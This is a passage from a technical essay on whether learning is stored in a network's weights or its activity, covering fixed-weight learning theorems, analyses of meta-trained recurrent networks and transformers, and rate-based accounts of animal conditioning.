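The learnable weights change during this process, but their values alone do not show which function the network has learned. After the network has learned to output +1 whatever the input, both learnable weights are positive when the input is +1, and one is negative when the input is −1. After it has learned always to output −1, the same two pairs of weights appear with the inputs swapped. Baxter concludes that the weights help create stable patterns in the network as a whole.

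Behaviour does constrain z in one respect. If two histories can lead to different later behaviour, they must have left different values of z. So a player who responds differently to each of the 286 possible sets of counts after ten pulls needs at least 286 values of z. With enough observations, we can learn how much an agent remembers and which details of its history affect its behaviour.

The argument also depends on allowing any training rule, because behaviour can refute a particular one. An agent that ends at 0.6 after both sequences in the table is not using a delta rule with a constant rate, in its weights or elsewhere, but it may still be changing its weights by another rule.

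### The fixed-weight learning theorem

The argument so far depends on fixed connections being able to compute U, which is a large assumption if U includes something as complicated as backpropagation. *Fixed-weight networks can learn* (Cotter and Conwell, 1990) proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that change weights. The theorem applied to most of the networks and algorithms then in use, and the paper demonstrated it by converting a backpropagation network into a fixed-weight one. It concluded that a system can show learning behaviour without changing its synaptic weights.

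Cotter and Conwell (1991), in *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, presented the result as an equivalence between learning algorithms and dynamical systems whose equations have fixed coefficients. They concluded that understanding a physiological network may require measuring fixed parameters spread throughout it. Younger and Redd (2010), in *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks*, call the 1991 result the Fixed-Weight Learning Theorem. They state that for any network that learns by changing its weights, together with its learning algorithm, there is an equivalent fixed-weight network that can learn every mapping the original can.

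Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell outline the conversion for a single connection:

1. Start with a connection of weight W and its learning rule, a function f that computes the new W from the old W, the input, the output and the error.
2. Build a network that approximates f, and feed its result back to it as an input. A loop of activity now carries W from each step to the next.
3. Replace the original connection with a unit that multiplies the input by this signal.
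4. If the design allows only ordinary units, replace the multiplying unit with a small network that approximates multiplication.

In the example of systems A and B, f is 0.8V + 0.2r, so one leaky unit computes it exactly. For more complicated rules, the proof relies on universal approximation, the fact that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired. This guarantees that a suitable network exists, but doesn't provide a way to find its weights. The converted network must be recurrent even if the original was not, because W now has to be maintained in a loop of activity.

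Approximation errors can accumulate in a loop because each step starts from the result of the last, including its error. Suppose every step adds an error of at most ε. In the leaky unit, old errors shrink by a fifth per step, so the total never exceeds 5ε. In a loop with a weight of 1, old errors do not shrink, so the total can reach nε after n steps. A good match over a long test therefore requires a smaller error per step.

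The converted network is also usually larger. One of Younger and Redd's networks could learn any mapping that a single neuron with one adjustable synapse can produce, but it needed 29 neurons and 100 synapses, with backpropagation built into its fixed weights. It took about 13 steps on average to learn a new mapping, which they describe as very comparable to ordinary step-by-step backpropagation. They wanted fixed weights because their optical computer passed laser beams through a screen whose grey levels served as the weights. The lasers could change in nanoseconds, but changing the screen took milliseconds, so they moved the learning from the screen to the beams.

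Comparing a hundred synapses with one overstates the difference in size, because it leaves out the machinery that an ordinary network needs to compute and apply its weight changes. The number of synapses also depends on the hardware. A general-purpose network for multiplying two signals took 13 neurons and 30 synapses, but when Younger and Redd encoded the signals as random pulses, simple logic could do the multiplication with 2 neurons and 5 synapses. *Universal Approximation by Phase Series and Fixed-Weight Networks* (Cotter and Conwell, 1993) describes a special case in which bringing the variable weights in as inputs only doubles the number of neurons.

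A recurrent network can acquire the ability to adapt with fixed weights through training, without anyone designing the mechanism by hand. Younger and colleagues suggested in 2001 that any recurrent network with random weights is already "a very inefficient learning machine", which gradient descent can improve. Prokhorov, Feldkamp and Tyukin likewise argued in *Adaptive behavior with fixed weights in RNN* (2002) that adaptive behaviour with fixed weights is a natural consequence of earlier training. One of the LSTMs in the 2001 experiments had to learn functions that a single neuron with two inputs and a bias (a constant term) can compute. Such a neuron has three numbers to adjust, its two input weights and its bias. After meta-training, the LSTM held three continuous values in its memory cells.

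### Transformers as fixed-weight learners

Similar results now exist for transformers. In *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that a frozen attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent on a simple predictor. The layer takes a set of examples and the predictor's current weights as input and returns the updated weights to any chosen accuracy. Further layers can carry out further steps. The guarantee covers only algorithms that attention can implement. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) gives an exact result for an algorithm that infers causal relations by repeatedly updating a matrix. A transformer with fixed weights keeps the matrix in its state, and each update returns the same values as the original algorithm.

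Moving a large network's weights into the input can require an extremely wide network. In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) construct a transformer that can reproduce any other attention-only transformer of a given shape while its own internal weights stay fixed. They encode the other network's weights in the embedding, the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors. The necessary width grows in proportion to the number of layers if each layer has one attention head (a separate attention calculation), but exponentially if each has several. For 8 heads and 12 layers, the dominant factor in the width of their construction is 8 to the power 12, or about 69 billion. They also prove that any method that reproduces the other network's attention patterns requires some exponential growth.

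Liu and colleagues count the embedding as part of the input, although most engineers would count it among the weights. The label depends on where one draws the boundary around the network. (One can even write attention itself as a temporary change of weights.)

*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) puts the weights of a "virtual" network into the prompt, where they take up space in the context window. The number of prompt tokens needed is at most the sum of the ranks of the weight matrices, where a matrix's rank is its number of linearly independent rows. *DeepThink* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that some of these guarantees require the designer to choose the class of functions, the accuracy and the number of steps before fixing the weights.

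### Learning that outlasts the teacher

What a network learns in its activity can persist after feedback stops, even if no weight changes. Many earlier fixed-weight systems needed a teaching signal throughout, but Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, trained networks of 500 to 3,000 neurons that did not.

The simplest task was to produce a sine wave of a given period. Each network output the wave and a "context" signal, and both fed back into the network. In pretraining, Klos and colleagues adjusted only the output weights, using waves with periods of 10, 15 and 20 time units, each paired with its own constant context value. They then froze all the weights, set a target wave with a new period, and fed the network the difference between its output and the target. Within 50 to 200 time units, the network's activity moved into a new cycle that matched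 the target, and the context signal settled near a new value. When they removed this error signal and held the context at its recent average, the network kept producing the new wave.

The networks could learn periods between the trained ones and slightly beyond them. They also learned much more complicated waves, sums of ten sine components and their harmonically related cosines, with a median success rate close to 90% for the largest networks. In another task, a network learned to imitate a pendulum of unfamiliar mass while random forces pushed the pendulum. When Klos and colleagues then switched to a regular triangular force, the network produced the correct new motion, so it cannot simply have been replaying earlier motions.

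This is good evidence that learning can persist after the teacher is removed without any weight change, but the experimenters supplied part of the memory by holding the context constant. They defend this by comparing it to the usual practice of freezing the weights during testing. The comparison is apt because a constant context adds a constant amount to each neuron's input. That makes it mathematically the same as a bias, which engineers usually count among the weights. The tasks also had to belong to the family used in pretraining, so the frozen weights already contained much of the solution.

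### Precision, capacity, decay and resets

A tester who knows a real agent's physical limits, such as its precision, can sometimes rule out one of the two locations. Younger and Redd give 8 to 12 bits as the usual precision of their laser signals. With 8 bits, a unit has 256 levels between 0 and 1, and if the hardware rounds to the nearest level, a change of less than about 0.002 has no effect. A leaky unit with a rate of 0.2 would stop changing once its error fell below 0.01. At a rate of 0.00005, which Wang and Kurth-Nelson used for their outer loop, no outcome could change it. If an agent with 8-bit activity and one such unit per estimate improved that slowly, it would have to be storing its progress somewhere else. The same calculation would also count against a weight stored at 8 bits.

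Capacity gives a similar argument. A fully connected recurrent network with 1,000 units has a million weights but only 1,000 activity values, so its activity at one moment cannot simply replace all its weights. Suppose a tester knows that an agent's state consists of 20 two-valued units. These have 1,048,576 possible settings, the same as the number of different histories that ten pulls of the two-armed bandit can produce. If the agent's later behaviour depended on every detail of eleven pulls, the state could not be its only memory. The tester could not conclude this without knowing the size of the state. Studies of human choice often make a comparable assumption about the capacity of working memory.

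Activity may also fade, but not all of it does. A unit that keeps 99% of its value at each step has 37% left after 100 steps and less than 0.005% after 1,000. If all of an agent's activity faded like this, a lasting response to a single event 1,000 steps ago would suggest that the weights had changed. However, Baxter's network settles into self-sustaining patterns, and the networks of Klos and colleagues return to their cycle after a small disturbance. Weights can decay too, if the training rule makes them.

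Resetting the agent seems to be the most direct test, but it is an intervention. Suppose A and B both predict 0.544, and a technician sets all activity back to its starting value. B then predicts 0.5 again, while A still predicts 0.544 once its constant input is back on. The test works because the technician knows what the reset has changed.

In a purely behavioural version, the tester might sound a tone that marks a new episode, impose a long delay or give the agent a distracting task to try to clear its activity. In the general argument, the tone is another input x, and U determines its effect. A network like B could ignore the tone and keep its estimate, and a training rule like A's could reset V to 0.5 whenever the tone sounded. The tester would then get the location wrong in both cases. The tester must already know what the tone does inside the agent to interpret the result.

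### Proof and evidence

The general argument shows that no behavioural test can locate learning without assumptions about how the agent works, but behaviour can still be evidence about where learning happens.

An observer who starts out thinking that an agent is equally likely to be A or B should still think so after a million pulls, because every choice had the same probability under both. More data would not reduce this uncertainty, as it would ordinary statistical uncertainty.

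Usually, though, an observer is comparing two broad classes of agents, whose typical members may behave quite differently. Imagine a laboratory that has built many agents of both kinds and, by examining their insides, found that 90% of those that learn by changing weights still favour the right arm after a week's break, compared with 10% of those that learn in their state. Suppose a new agent from this laboratory is equally likely to be of either kind. If it still favours the right arm after a week's break, the odds that it learns by changing weights are 9 to 1. The general argument still holds, because some state-based agents also behave this way.

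An agent's size can be evidence in the same way. Someone who expects agents to be compact has reason to doubt that a small one contains a fixed-weight version of backpropagation. Size is weak evidence in the two-armed bandit task, where a few gated units are enough to adapt.

The laboratory's percentages came from inspecting agents' internals, and they apply only to agents made in a similar way. Meta-training on tasks with week-long gaps would probably produce many more state-based agents that remember across the gap. Passing the test would then be much weaker evidence of weight change. Nobody knows how often each mechanism produces a given pattern of behaviour in animals, so two researchers can watch the same animal and reasonably disagree about which mechanism it uses to learn.

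## What the state of meta-trained networks has been found to compute

Once experimenters have frozen a network's weights and know that it learns in its state, they can record every activation, which nobody can do in an animal. The recordings alone don't reveal which procedure the network uses to learn. Ortega and colleagues' theory predicts Bayesian behaviour from a fully trained network, and several groups have looked inside trained networks to see how they produce this behaviour.

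### Comparing learners as state machines

A recurrent network with fixed weights and a fixed starting state is a state machine, meaning that it has a set of possible states, a rule for updating its state and a rule for producing an output from it. A Bayes-optimal learner is also a state machine, and its states are counts or similar summaries of its observations. Mikulik and colleagues compared the two using simulation, a concept from theoretical computer science.

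Two machines, a counter and a list-keeper, predict the tosses of a coin. The counter stores the number of heads and the number of tails, while the list-keeper stores every toss in order and counts them whenever it has to predict. Both give the probability of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), so their predictions are the same for every sequence of tosses and can't be used to tell the machines apart.

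The counter simulates the list-keeper if there is a map φ that translates every state of the list-keeper into a state of the counter and respects both of the machine's rules. Write U and R for the list-keeper's update and readout, and U′ and R′ for the counter's. Then for every state z and input x,

φ(U(z, x)) = U′(φ(z), x), and R(z) = R′(φ(z)).

In words, updating a state and then translating it must give the same result as translating it and then updating, and a state and its translation must give the same output. Here φ counts the heads and tails in the list.

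No map works in the other direction, from the counter's states to the list-keeper's. The orders heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the list-keeper in two different states but the counter in the same one, with two heads and one tail. Any map would assign a single list to that count, and the list would be wrong for at least one of the orders. Two machines are computationally equivalent only if each simulates the other, so these two are not equivalent, although their predictions never differ.

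Because the states of trained networks are long lists of continuous numbers, Mikulik and colleagues had to use an approximate version. They fed the same inputs to a trained network and to the optimal learner, then trained a separate small network to translate the first learner's states into the second's. They did this in both directions and measured two errors on new input sequences. State dissimilarity is the average squared distance between the translated state and the second learner's actual state. Output dissimilarity is the difference between the first learner's output and the output the second learner produces when it starts from the translated state.

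The 14 tasks all had known optimal solutions. In ten of them, the network predicted the next observation, which was a coin toss, one of three outcomes, or a continuous quantity, depending on the task. The other four were two-armed bandits. Episodes lasted 20 steps. The networks were LSTMs, with states of 64 numbers for the prediction tasks and 512 for the bandits, and each task had 10 training runs.

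The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal learners. Separate runs differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. (For the bandits, the comparison covers rewards and not individual choices, because more than one policy can be optimal.)

Mapping the network's internal states to the optimal learner's states worked well on both measures, but mapping in the reverse direction often produced noticeably wrong outputs.

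Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks resemble the list-keeper to some extent, so that heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to different internal states. With a uniform prior, the correct probability of another head is 0.6 in both cases. Training scores only the prediction, so it doesn't directly reward the network for merging the two states. The state is then a sufficient statistic but not a minimal one, because it keeps details irrelevant to the task. A translator trained to reduce squared error would tend to output a point between the two states. The network may never reach that point in normal operation, so its output there could be anything.

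Part of the output error may come from how Mikulik and colleagues started a network from a translated state. They set the two to four directions in which its activity varied most and fixed all the others at their averages. The main directions accounted for 88 to 97% of the variation in the trained networks, but an output can depend on the remainder. The extra memory is still a plausible explanation, and other work on different tasks has found similar signs of it.

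### Why decoding a belief is weak evidence

Decoding is a simpler and more common way to study a network's state. A researcher trains a second model, the decoder, to recover a quantity from the network's activity, such as the belief a Bayesian learner would hold at that moment. If the decoder does well on new data, the activity contains information about that quantity. Half of the simulation test, the translation from network states to optimal states, is a form of decoding.

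Mikulik and colleagues also applied this translation to untrained networks with random weights. The state error was often no higher than for the trained networks. They attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network tends to produce a different pattern of activity for each input history. Its state therefore preserves the history, and a flexible decoder can calculate the belief from it.

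A single leaky unit is enough to show how this happens. Take system B from the previous section, change its rate to one half, start it at 0 and enter heads as 1 and tails as 0. Each of the eight possible sequences of three tosses leaves the unit at a different value:

| Activity after three tosses | Sequence | Number of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | tails, tails, tails | 0 |
| 1/8 | heads, tails, tails | 1 |
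| 2/8 | tails, heads, tails | 1 |
| 3/8 | heads, heads, tails | 2 |
| 4/8 | tails, tails, heads | 1 |
| 5/8 | heads, tails, heads | 2 |
| 6/8 | tails, heads, heads | 2 |
| 7/8 | heads, heads, heads | 3 |

A decoder that stores this table recovers the number of heads perfectly, and from it the Bayesian prediction. But the unit only keeps a running average that favours recent tosses, so the decoder does the counting. A linear decoder, which can only multiply the activity by a constant and add another constant, would make mistakes, because the number of heads falls from 2 to 1 as the activity rises from 3/8 to 4/8. Using a linear decoder therefore limits how much of the computation the decoder can do itself, though even a successful one doesn't show that the network uses the information.

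A network can also receive information in a form it fails to use. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks without recurrence that received a window of recent observations as input. Short windows hurt performance badly. On some tasks, networks with a window as long as the episode performed almost as well as the LSTM, but on others performance levelled off below the LSTM's.

Kuo and colleagues found the same reservoir effect in their own untrained networks, whose recurrent states they could translate into Bayesian beliefs with little error. But these networks failed the output half of the simulation test, because their actions were far from those an optimal player would choose given the translated beliefs.

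Following a network through training gives better evidence than a single successful decoding. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, to follow networks trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with hidden variables. As training went on, the networks' activity carried more information about the variables that mattered for good control and less about those that did not. There is no reason to expect a random reservoir to favour the relevant variables, so training must have shaped what the state kept. Networks whose states carried more of the relevant belief also performed better, but this is a correlation and does not show how the network gets from its state to an action.

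### Equal returns from different states

Kuo and colleagues asked whether a different training signal would produce more compact states. They compared an ordinary agent of the kind that Duan and colleagues called RL² with a variant. Both have a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a narrow layer, the bottleneck, which feeds the part of the network that chooses actions. Reward trains the whole RL² network. In the variant, reward trains only the part that chooses actions, while the recurrent layer and bottleneck learn only to predict the next observation and reward, with a penalty that discourages the bottleneck from changing its estimate more than the evidence requires.

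Both agents came close to the optimal return on the ordinary two-armed bandit and on bandits whose arms switch between good and bad periods. But the predictive agent's bottleneck was much closer to the Bayesian beliefs than the other agent's was. The difference was clearest in the translation from Bayesian states to network states, which is hard when the network keeps unnecessary detail.

The Tiger task adds a decision about when to stop gathering evidence. A tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. The treasure door gains the player 10 points and the tiger's door loses 100, so opening a door gains points on average only if the player is more than about 91% sure. Each listen loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's door with 80% or 70% accuracy. If the tiger stays put, two agreeing sounds raise the player's confidence to 94% at 80% accuracy but only to 84% at 70%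 accuracy, where a third raises it to 93%. In the dynamic version, the tiger also changes doors with a probability of 0.1 at every step, so older sounds become less informative. At 70% accuracy, even an endless run of agreeing sounds never raises confidence above about 92%, which is barely over the threshold for opening a door.

Only the predictive agent came close to the optimum on this hardest version. The agents' returns differed on only one other task, which Kuo and colleagues call the oracle bandit. It is a six-pull version of the eleven-armed bandit described earlier, in which one low-reward arm reveals the position of the best arm. Their RL² agent learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use the information. Wang and colleagues' agent had solved a similar task, so this failure isn't a general limit of training on reward alone. Kuo and colleagues consider their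 version harder because the size of the reward is the only clue.

The table gives, in hundredths, the state errors that Kuo and colleagues measured at the bottleneck when translating from Bayesian to network states.

| Task | Agents with near-optimal return | RL² | Predictive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Both | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Switching bandit, similar arms | Both | 2.38 | 1.09 |
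| Dynamic Tiger, 80% accuracy | Both | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 70% accuracy | Predictive only | 7.10 | 2.30 |
| Oracle bandit | Predictive only | 51.29 | 2.33 |

In dynamic Tiger, RL² is near-optimal at one of the two accuracies but not at the other, yet the state errors barely change. So an observer could not infer from the return how Bayesian the state is, and the state error does not reliably predict the return.

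The compactness is also confined to the bottleneck. In the recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next, the corresponding error on the two-armed bandit was 21.37 for the predictive agent and 11.43 for RL². The predictive agent seems to keep a less compact memory in this layer and extract a compact belief from it at each step, so whether its state is close to Bayesian depends on which layer one examines.

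Kuo and colleagues argue that a tidier representation helps an agent cope with changes to the task, even if it doesn't improve returns on the original one. They took agents trained on dynamic Tiger with 70% accuracy and tested them at 80% without further training. The predictive agent's average return was -15.94, which they describe as near-optimal, while RL² averaged -25.56. They also trained both agents on oracle bandits whose best arm was always among the first five, then moved it to the other five, and the predictive agent learned faster.

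The Tiger result is ambiguous because RL² had already fallen short on the training version. Its lower score at 80% could reflect a poor policy carried over from training rather than a specific difficulty with transfer. A cleaner test would start with agents that earn the same return in training, as they do on the ordinary bandit, and then change the task.

### The two-step task revisited

Wang and Kurth-Nelson's evidence for planning came from the two-step task, where their networks' choices and prediction errors resembled those of a model-based learner. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) point out that other strategies could produce the same patterns. They trained networks of the same type, LSTMs with 48 units, and examined how the networks' preferences changed from trial to trial.

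In this version of the task, each action leads to its usual room 80% of the time. One room gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these rates swap with a probability of 0.025 on each trial. The networks averaged 0.64 rewards per trial. A player who always knew the better room would average 0.68, and one who guessed would average 0.5.

At least two procedures could earn rewards at about this rate. A model-based learner keeps a value for each room, updates it by a delta rule, and calculates each action's value from the chance that it leads to each room. A Bayesian learner tracks the probability that room 1 is currently the good one and favours the action that usually leads to the room more likely to be good. If action B unexpectedly leads to room 1 and a reward follows, both learners become more inclined to choose A, so the classic sign of planning doesn't distinguish them.

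The size of the change can distinguish a Bayesian learner from a delta rule. Suppose a visit to room 1 brings no reward. A Bayesian who was 50% sure that room 1 was the good one drops to 21.5%, after allowing for a possible swap. One who was 95% sure drops only to 81%, because a single failure is weak evidence against a strong belief. A delta rule makes a larger change when the value starts higher, because the prediction error is larger. With a learning rate of 0.3, a value of 0.5 falls by 0.15 and a value of 0.95 falls by 0.285.

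Ji-An and colleagues plotted each network's preference between the two actions against how that preference changed after each kind of outcome. The pattern resembled the Bayesian learner's and differed from those of the model-based learners, even after they had fitted both kinds of learner to the network's behaviour. The distinction is easy to miss. In an earlier analysis, *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) found that both kinds of model fitted such networks well, but only the Bayesian one reproduced the networks' choice probabilities trial by trial.

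These networks therefore seem to do something simpler than looking ahead. Their state tracks which room currently gives reward, and their weights can hold the rest of what the task requires. This removes much of the reason for thinking that Wang and Kurth-Nelson's networks planned, though it does not prove that those networks worked the same way.

The trained networks did not match Bayesian inference perfectly. In exact inference on this task, the current belief is a single number that determines how far the next outcome will move it. In the trained networks, the same preference could lead to slightly different changes depending on the earlier sequence of inputs. Ji-An and colleagues call this a "history effect". One would expect it if the network's state keeps more of the past than it needs, as Mikulik and colleagues had suspected of their own networks. Before training converged, the networks'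 internal representations did not resemble those of any of the familiar models.

In this analysis, researchers could read the network's exact probability of choosing each action on every trial, whereas with an animal they can observe only the choice.

### A transformer that stores partial answers

The procedures described so far are familiar, and the networks carry them out more or less exactly. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, found one that fits the usual categories less well. They used supervised learning to train a three-layer transformer on navigation tasks modelled on rodent experiments. The transformer receives a record of another agent's exploration of an environment, followed by its own current location, and learns to output the best action. It is then tested in a new environment with its weights frozen.

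One family of tasks used a five-by-five grid with a reward hidden in one square. The agent saw each square as a list of ten numbers, and the lists were new in every test environment. The transformer came close to the maximum return when the record contained only one encounter with the reward, even from starting points at least six steps away. Standard value-learning algorithms trained on the same record did worse, unsurprisingly, since the transformer's weights already held a great deal of information about how grids are laid out.

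When the record showed only a roundabout route to the reward, the transformer also took a shorter route in over 60% of simulations, often through squares that were not in the record. An agent acting at random took a shorter route in 2%. A psychologist who saw an animal do this might well conclude that it was consulting a mental map and planning a path.

Fang and Rajan looked for signs of both standard kinds of reinforcement learning. A typical model-free learner would store the value of each location, meaning the future reward to expect from it. A linear decoder could recover values from the transformer's activity in the grid. But it worked better when they defined value by straight-line distance to the reward than when they used the moves actually available, which suggests that the decoder was picking up geometry. In their other tasks, tree-shaped mazes, the decoder could recover values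 only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too short a range to guide an agent through a maze with 127 locations.

Under Fang and Rajan's definition, a planner has to retrieve the steps between its location and the goal when it makes a decision. They estimated how much each stored step contributed to the transformer's choice. Steps near the current location and near the goal mattered, but those in between had little or no influence. When they blocked the transformer's access to stored steps in the middle of the path at the moment of choice, it still chose correctly. This is stronger evidence than decoding, which shows only what information the network's activity contains, because blocking access tests whether the network needs that information.

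In the grid, the transformer seems to work out coordinates for the squares, find the direction from its current square to the reward, and move that way. The direction appears in the middle layer. Blocking that layer's access to stored steps near the current square or the reward made the transformer's choices worse, while doing the same in either of the other layers had little effect. Finding a direction explains the shortcuts without requiring a search through possible paths.

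The tree mazes require a different method, and the transformer's method exploits a quirk of the task. Turning left or right is the best action at only 6 of the 127 locations, all on the path from the root of the tree to the reward. Elsewhere, the agent should usually back up towards the root. As the transformer processes the record, it appears to link steps backwards from the reward to the root and mark the stored steps that lie on this path. To choose an action, it checks whether a marked step involves the agent's current location. If one does, it reads off the correct turn, and otherwise it backs up.

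Several tests support this account. A decoder could identify from the stored activity which steps were on the path. When Fang and Rajan restricted the last layer to stored steps involving the current location, the transformer's output was unaffected. When they restricted it to stored steps off the path, its choices got worse.

Fang and Rajan conclude that the transformer caches intermediate results in its memory of the record, rather than using model-free learning or model-based planning. Their tests rule out planning at the moment of choice, but the transformer's earlier work of linking steps backwards from a goal could reasonably be called planning, depending partly on the definition. The account also comes mainly from the best of five trained networks, so other runs might have produced other solutions. It does not describe transformers in general, since some can carry out temporal-difference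 learning, a standard way of learning values, in their activations.

Because its weights were frozen, this transformer must have kept what it had learned in its activations. Its fast adaptation and use of shortcuts would still have suggested that it was planning. Even when we know where a network stores what it learns, we can't identify its algorithm from performance alone, because different algorithms can perform equally well. Researchers had to block parts of this network's memory to discover that the path to the reward played no part in its final choice.

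## Event rates or associative strengths: the inference from animal conditioning

Researchers can see only a small part of what happens in an animal's brain, so they often infer how it learns from what it does. Conditioning is the standard example. A rat hears a tone, receives food, and after enough repetitions starts poking its nose into the food tray when the tone begins. *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2025) describes two views of what the rat has learned. On the classical view, events close together in time become associated, and the response reflects the strength of the association. On the other view, animals learn how events are distributed in time. The best-known version, Rate Estimation Theory (Gallistel and Gibbon, 2000), holds that animals measure how often events occur and compare the rates.

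Gallistel and several colleagues also argue that if conditioning does not consist of strengthening and weakening associations, then changes in the strength of synapses are a poor candidate for its mechanism. The behavioural evidence that rates matter is good, but the inference from it to a claim about synapses is much weaker.

### Informativeness

Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, starts by distinguishing the probability of reward from the rate of reward. The probability is the number of rewards divided by the total number of rewards and failures. The rate is the number of rewards divided by the time spent collecting them. The informativeness of a cue, written ι, is the reward rate during the cue divided by the overall reward rate in the experimental chamber.

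Suppose a 10-second cue comes on once in every 100-second cycle and always ends with food. The rat gets one reward per 10 seconds of cue and one per 100 seconds overall, so ι is 10. If the experimenter rewards only half of the cues, the rates fall to one per 20 seconds of cue and one per 200 seconds overall, and ι is still 10. If the experimenter instead deletes every other trial, cue and food together, the rat still gets one reward per 10 seconds of cue, but the overall rate drops to one per 200 seconds, so ι rises to 20.

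The logarithm of the informativeness ι measures how much the cue reduces uncertainty about when the next reward will come, assuming rewards arrive at random times. An ι of 10 corresponds to 3.3 bits. Gallistel gives the extreme example of an animal that spends six hours in a chamber, hears a noise and gets a shock one second later. Here ι is 21,600, which corresponds to 14.4 bits, and he argues that one such experience should be enough for learning.

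Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, fit a simple formula to older data on pigeons learning to peck a lit key for food. The median number of rewards before the response appears is about

n = 297/(ι − 1).

The table applies it to the example.

| Change to the schedule | ι | Rewards needed | Trials needed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 33 | 33 | 55 minutes |
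| Every interval doubled | 10 | 33 | 33 | 110 minutes |
| Half of the cues rewarded | 10 | 33 | 66 | 110 minutes |
| Every other trial deleted | 20 | 16 | 16 | 53 minutes |

In the second row, stretching all the intervals by the same factor leaves the number of trials needed unchanged, which illustrates timescale invariance. The last row is perhaps the most surprising, because the response appears in about the same time with half as many training trials. A delta rule that updates once per cue with a constant learning rate would need as many trials as before, and so twice the time.

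Associative theorists can reply that the time between cues matters too, because the animal learns that the chamber alone brings no food. To model this, Rescorla and Wagner divided one experiment into imaginary two-minute trials and updated the associations once in each. Gallistel objects that nothing in the experiment marks these trials. Making them shorter adds trials without reward while the number of rewards stays the same, so every probability of reward shrinks towards zero.

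That objection is weaker than it seems. With one-second pieces, the average reward per piece in the example is 0.1 during the cue and 0.01 overall. With half-second pieces, the averages are 0.05 and 0.005, but their ratio is still 10. A delta rule that tracked these averages would therefore, in effect, be estimating rates. The main problem for such a rule is timescale invariance, because a constant learning rate per piece makes old evidence fade over a fixed number of seconds, whether rewards are seconds or hours apart.

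### How quickly rats and mice learn

The pigeon results came from experiments with cues of 1 to 64 seconds and gaps of 6 to 768 seconds between them. Longer cues slowed learning and longer gaps sped it up, but lengthening both in proportion made no difference. Studies of rats and mice had given mixed results, so Harris and Gallistel trained 176 rats in 14 groups, with values of ι from 1.5 to 300. The cue was a small light inside the food tray. They made cue length and time between rewards nearly uncorrelated across groups, and recorded when each rat began to poke more often during the cue than overall.

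Informativeness predicted the number of trials well. On logarithmic scales, its correlation with the group medians was between −0.84 and −0.92, depending on how strict the criterion for learning was. Cue length alone did not correlate significantly with the medians, and the time between rewards had no separate effect once the analysis accounted for informativeness.

The fit to the pigeon formula was looser. Except at low values of ι, the formula implies that doubling ι halves the number of trials, a slope of about −1 on logarithmic scales. The rats' slopes were between −0.60 and −0.68, mainly because the four groups with the highest ι learned more slowly than expected. Harris and Gallistel suspect that these rats did not find the first pellets promptly, since nobody had trained them to use the food tray. In a separate experiment, rats took a median of 39 seconds to find their first pellet.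 A delay that long would reduce an ι of 300 to 80, but an ι of 1.5 only to 1.26. Without those four groups, the slopes were between −0.75 and −0.93.

The result also depends on the choice of criterion. An earlier rat study by Kirkpatrick and Church found no effect of ι, and when Harris and Gallistel applied its method to their own data, the correlation was no longer significant. They argue that such methods do not separate when a response first appears from how strong it later becomes. Reviewers of the first version of *Information, certainty, and learning* thought its claim that rats and pigeons share exactly the same parameter needed clarification on several points.

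After long training, the rats' response rate during the cue depended on the cue's reward rate rather than on ι. They poked about 22 times per expected reward. Between cues they poked at the rate expected if they attributed about half of the overall reward rate to the chamber. Harris and Gallistel take the proportionality between response rate and reward rate as further evidence that rats encode rates. A running average would also produce it, because a leaky unit updated every second settles at a value proportional to the reward rate.

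One-trial learning is harder for a simple delta rule to explain. Outside the two groups with the lowest ι, 33 of 144 rats met the most lenient criterion after a single reward, although the statistical evidence was significant for only 30% of them. At that point, the cue and the chamber have each been paired with food once. The hour of waiting beforehand cannot have weakened the chamber's association, because the rat did not yet expect food and so had no prediction error. A learner that had been timing its stay in the chamber could count that hour as time without food.

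Harris and Gallistel rely on earlier work, rather than their own experiment, for comparisons involving partial reinforcement or deleted trials. In one rat study, leaving out the food on two of every three trials did not impair conditioning, but adding two unrewarded cues between rewarded trials, which lowers ι, did. Both schedules have two unrewarded cues for each reward, so a theory based only on the proportion of rewarded cues would have trouble explaining the difference.

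Burke's *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2025) tested deletion on a large scale in mice. According to Nautilus, some mice heard a sound and received sugar water every 30 to 60 seconds, and others every 5 to 10 minutes. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning* reports that both groups learned in the same total time, and that dopamine signals followed the same pattern. Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, who led the work with Dennis Burke, had expected the first experiments to refute the prediction. The researchers describe the result as a learning rate that grows in proportion to the time between rewards. This description keeps the delta rule's terms and changes only the learning rate, so the result does not force a choice between the two vocabularies.

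### Cues that signal no food

A theory based on pairing has particular difficulty with a cue that never accompanies food. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) gave rats food pellets at random times, but only in the silences between tones. The end of the tone is the useful signal here, so ι is the reward rate during silence divided by the overall rate. With 80-second tones, 20-second silences and three pellets per minute of silence, the overall rate is 0.6 pellets per minute and ι is 5.

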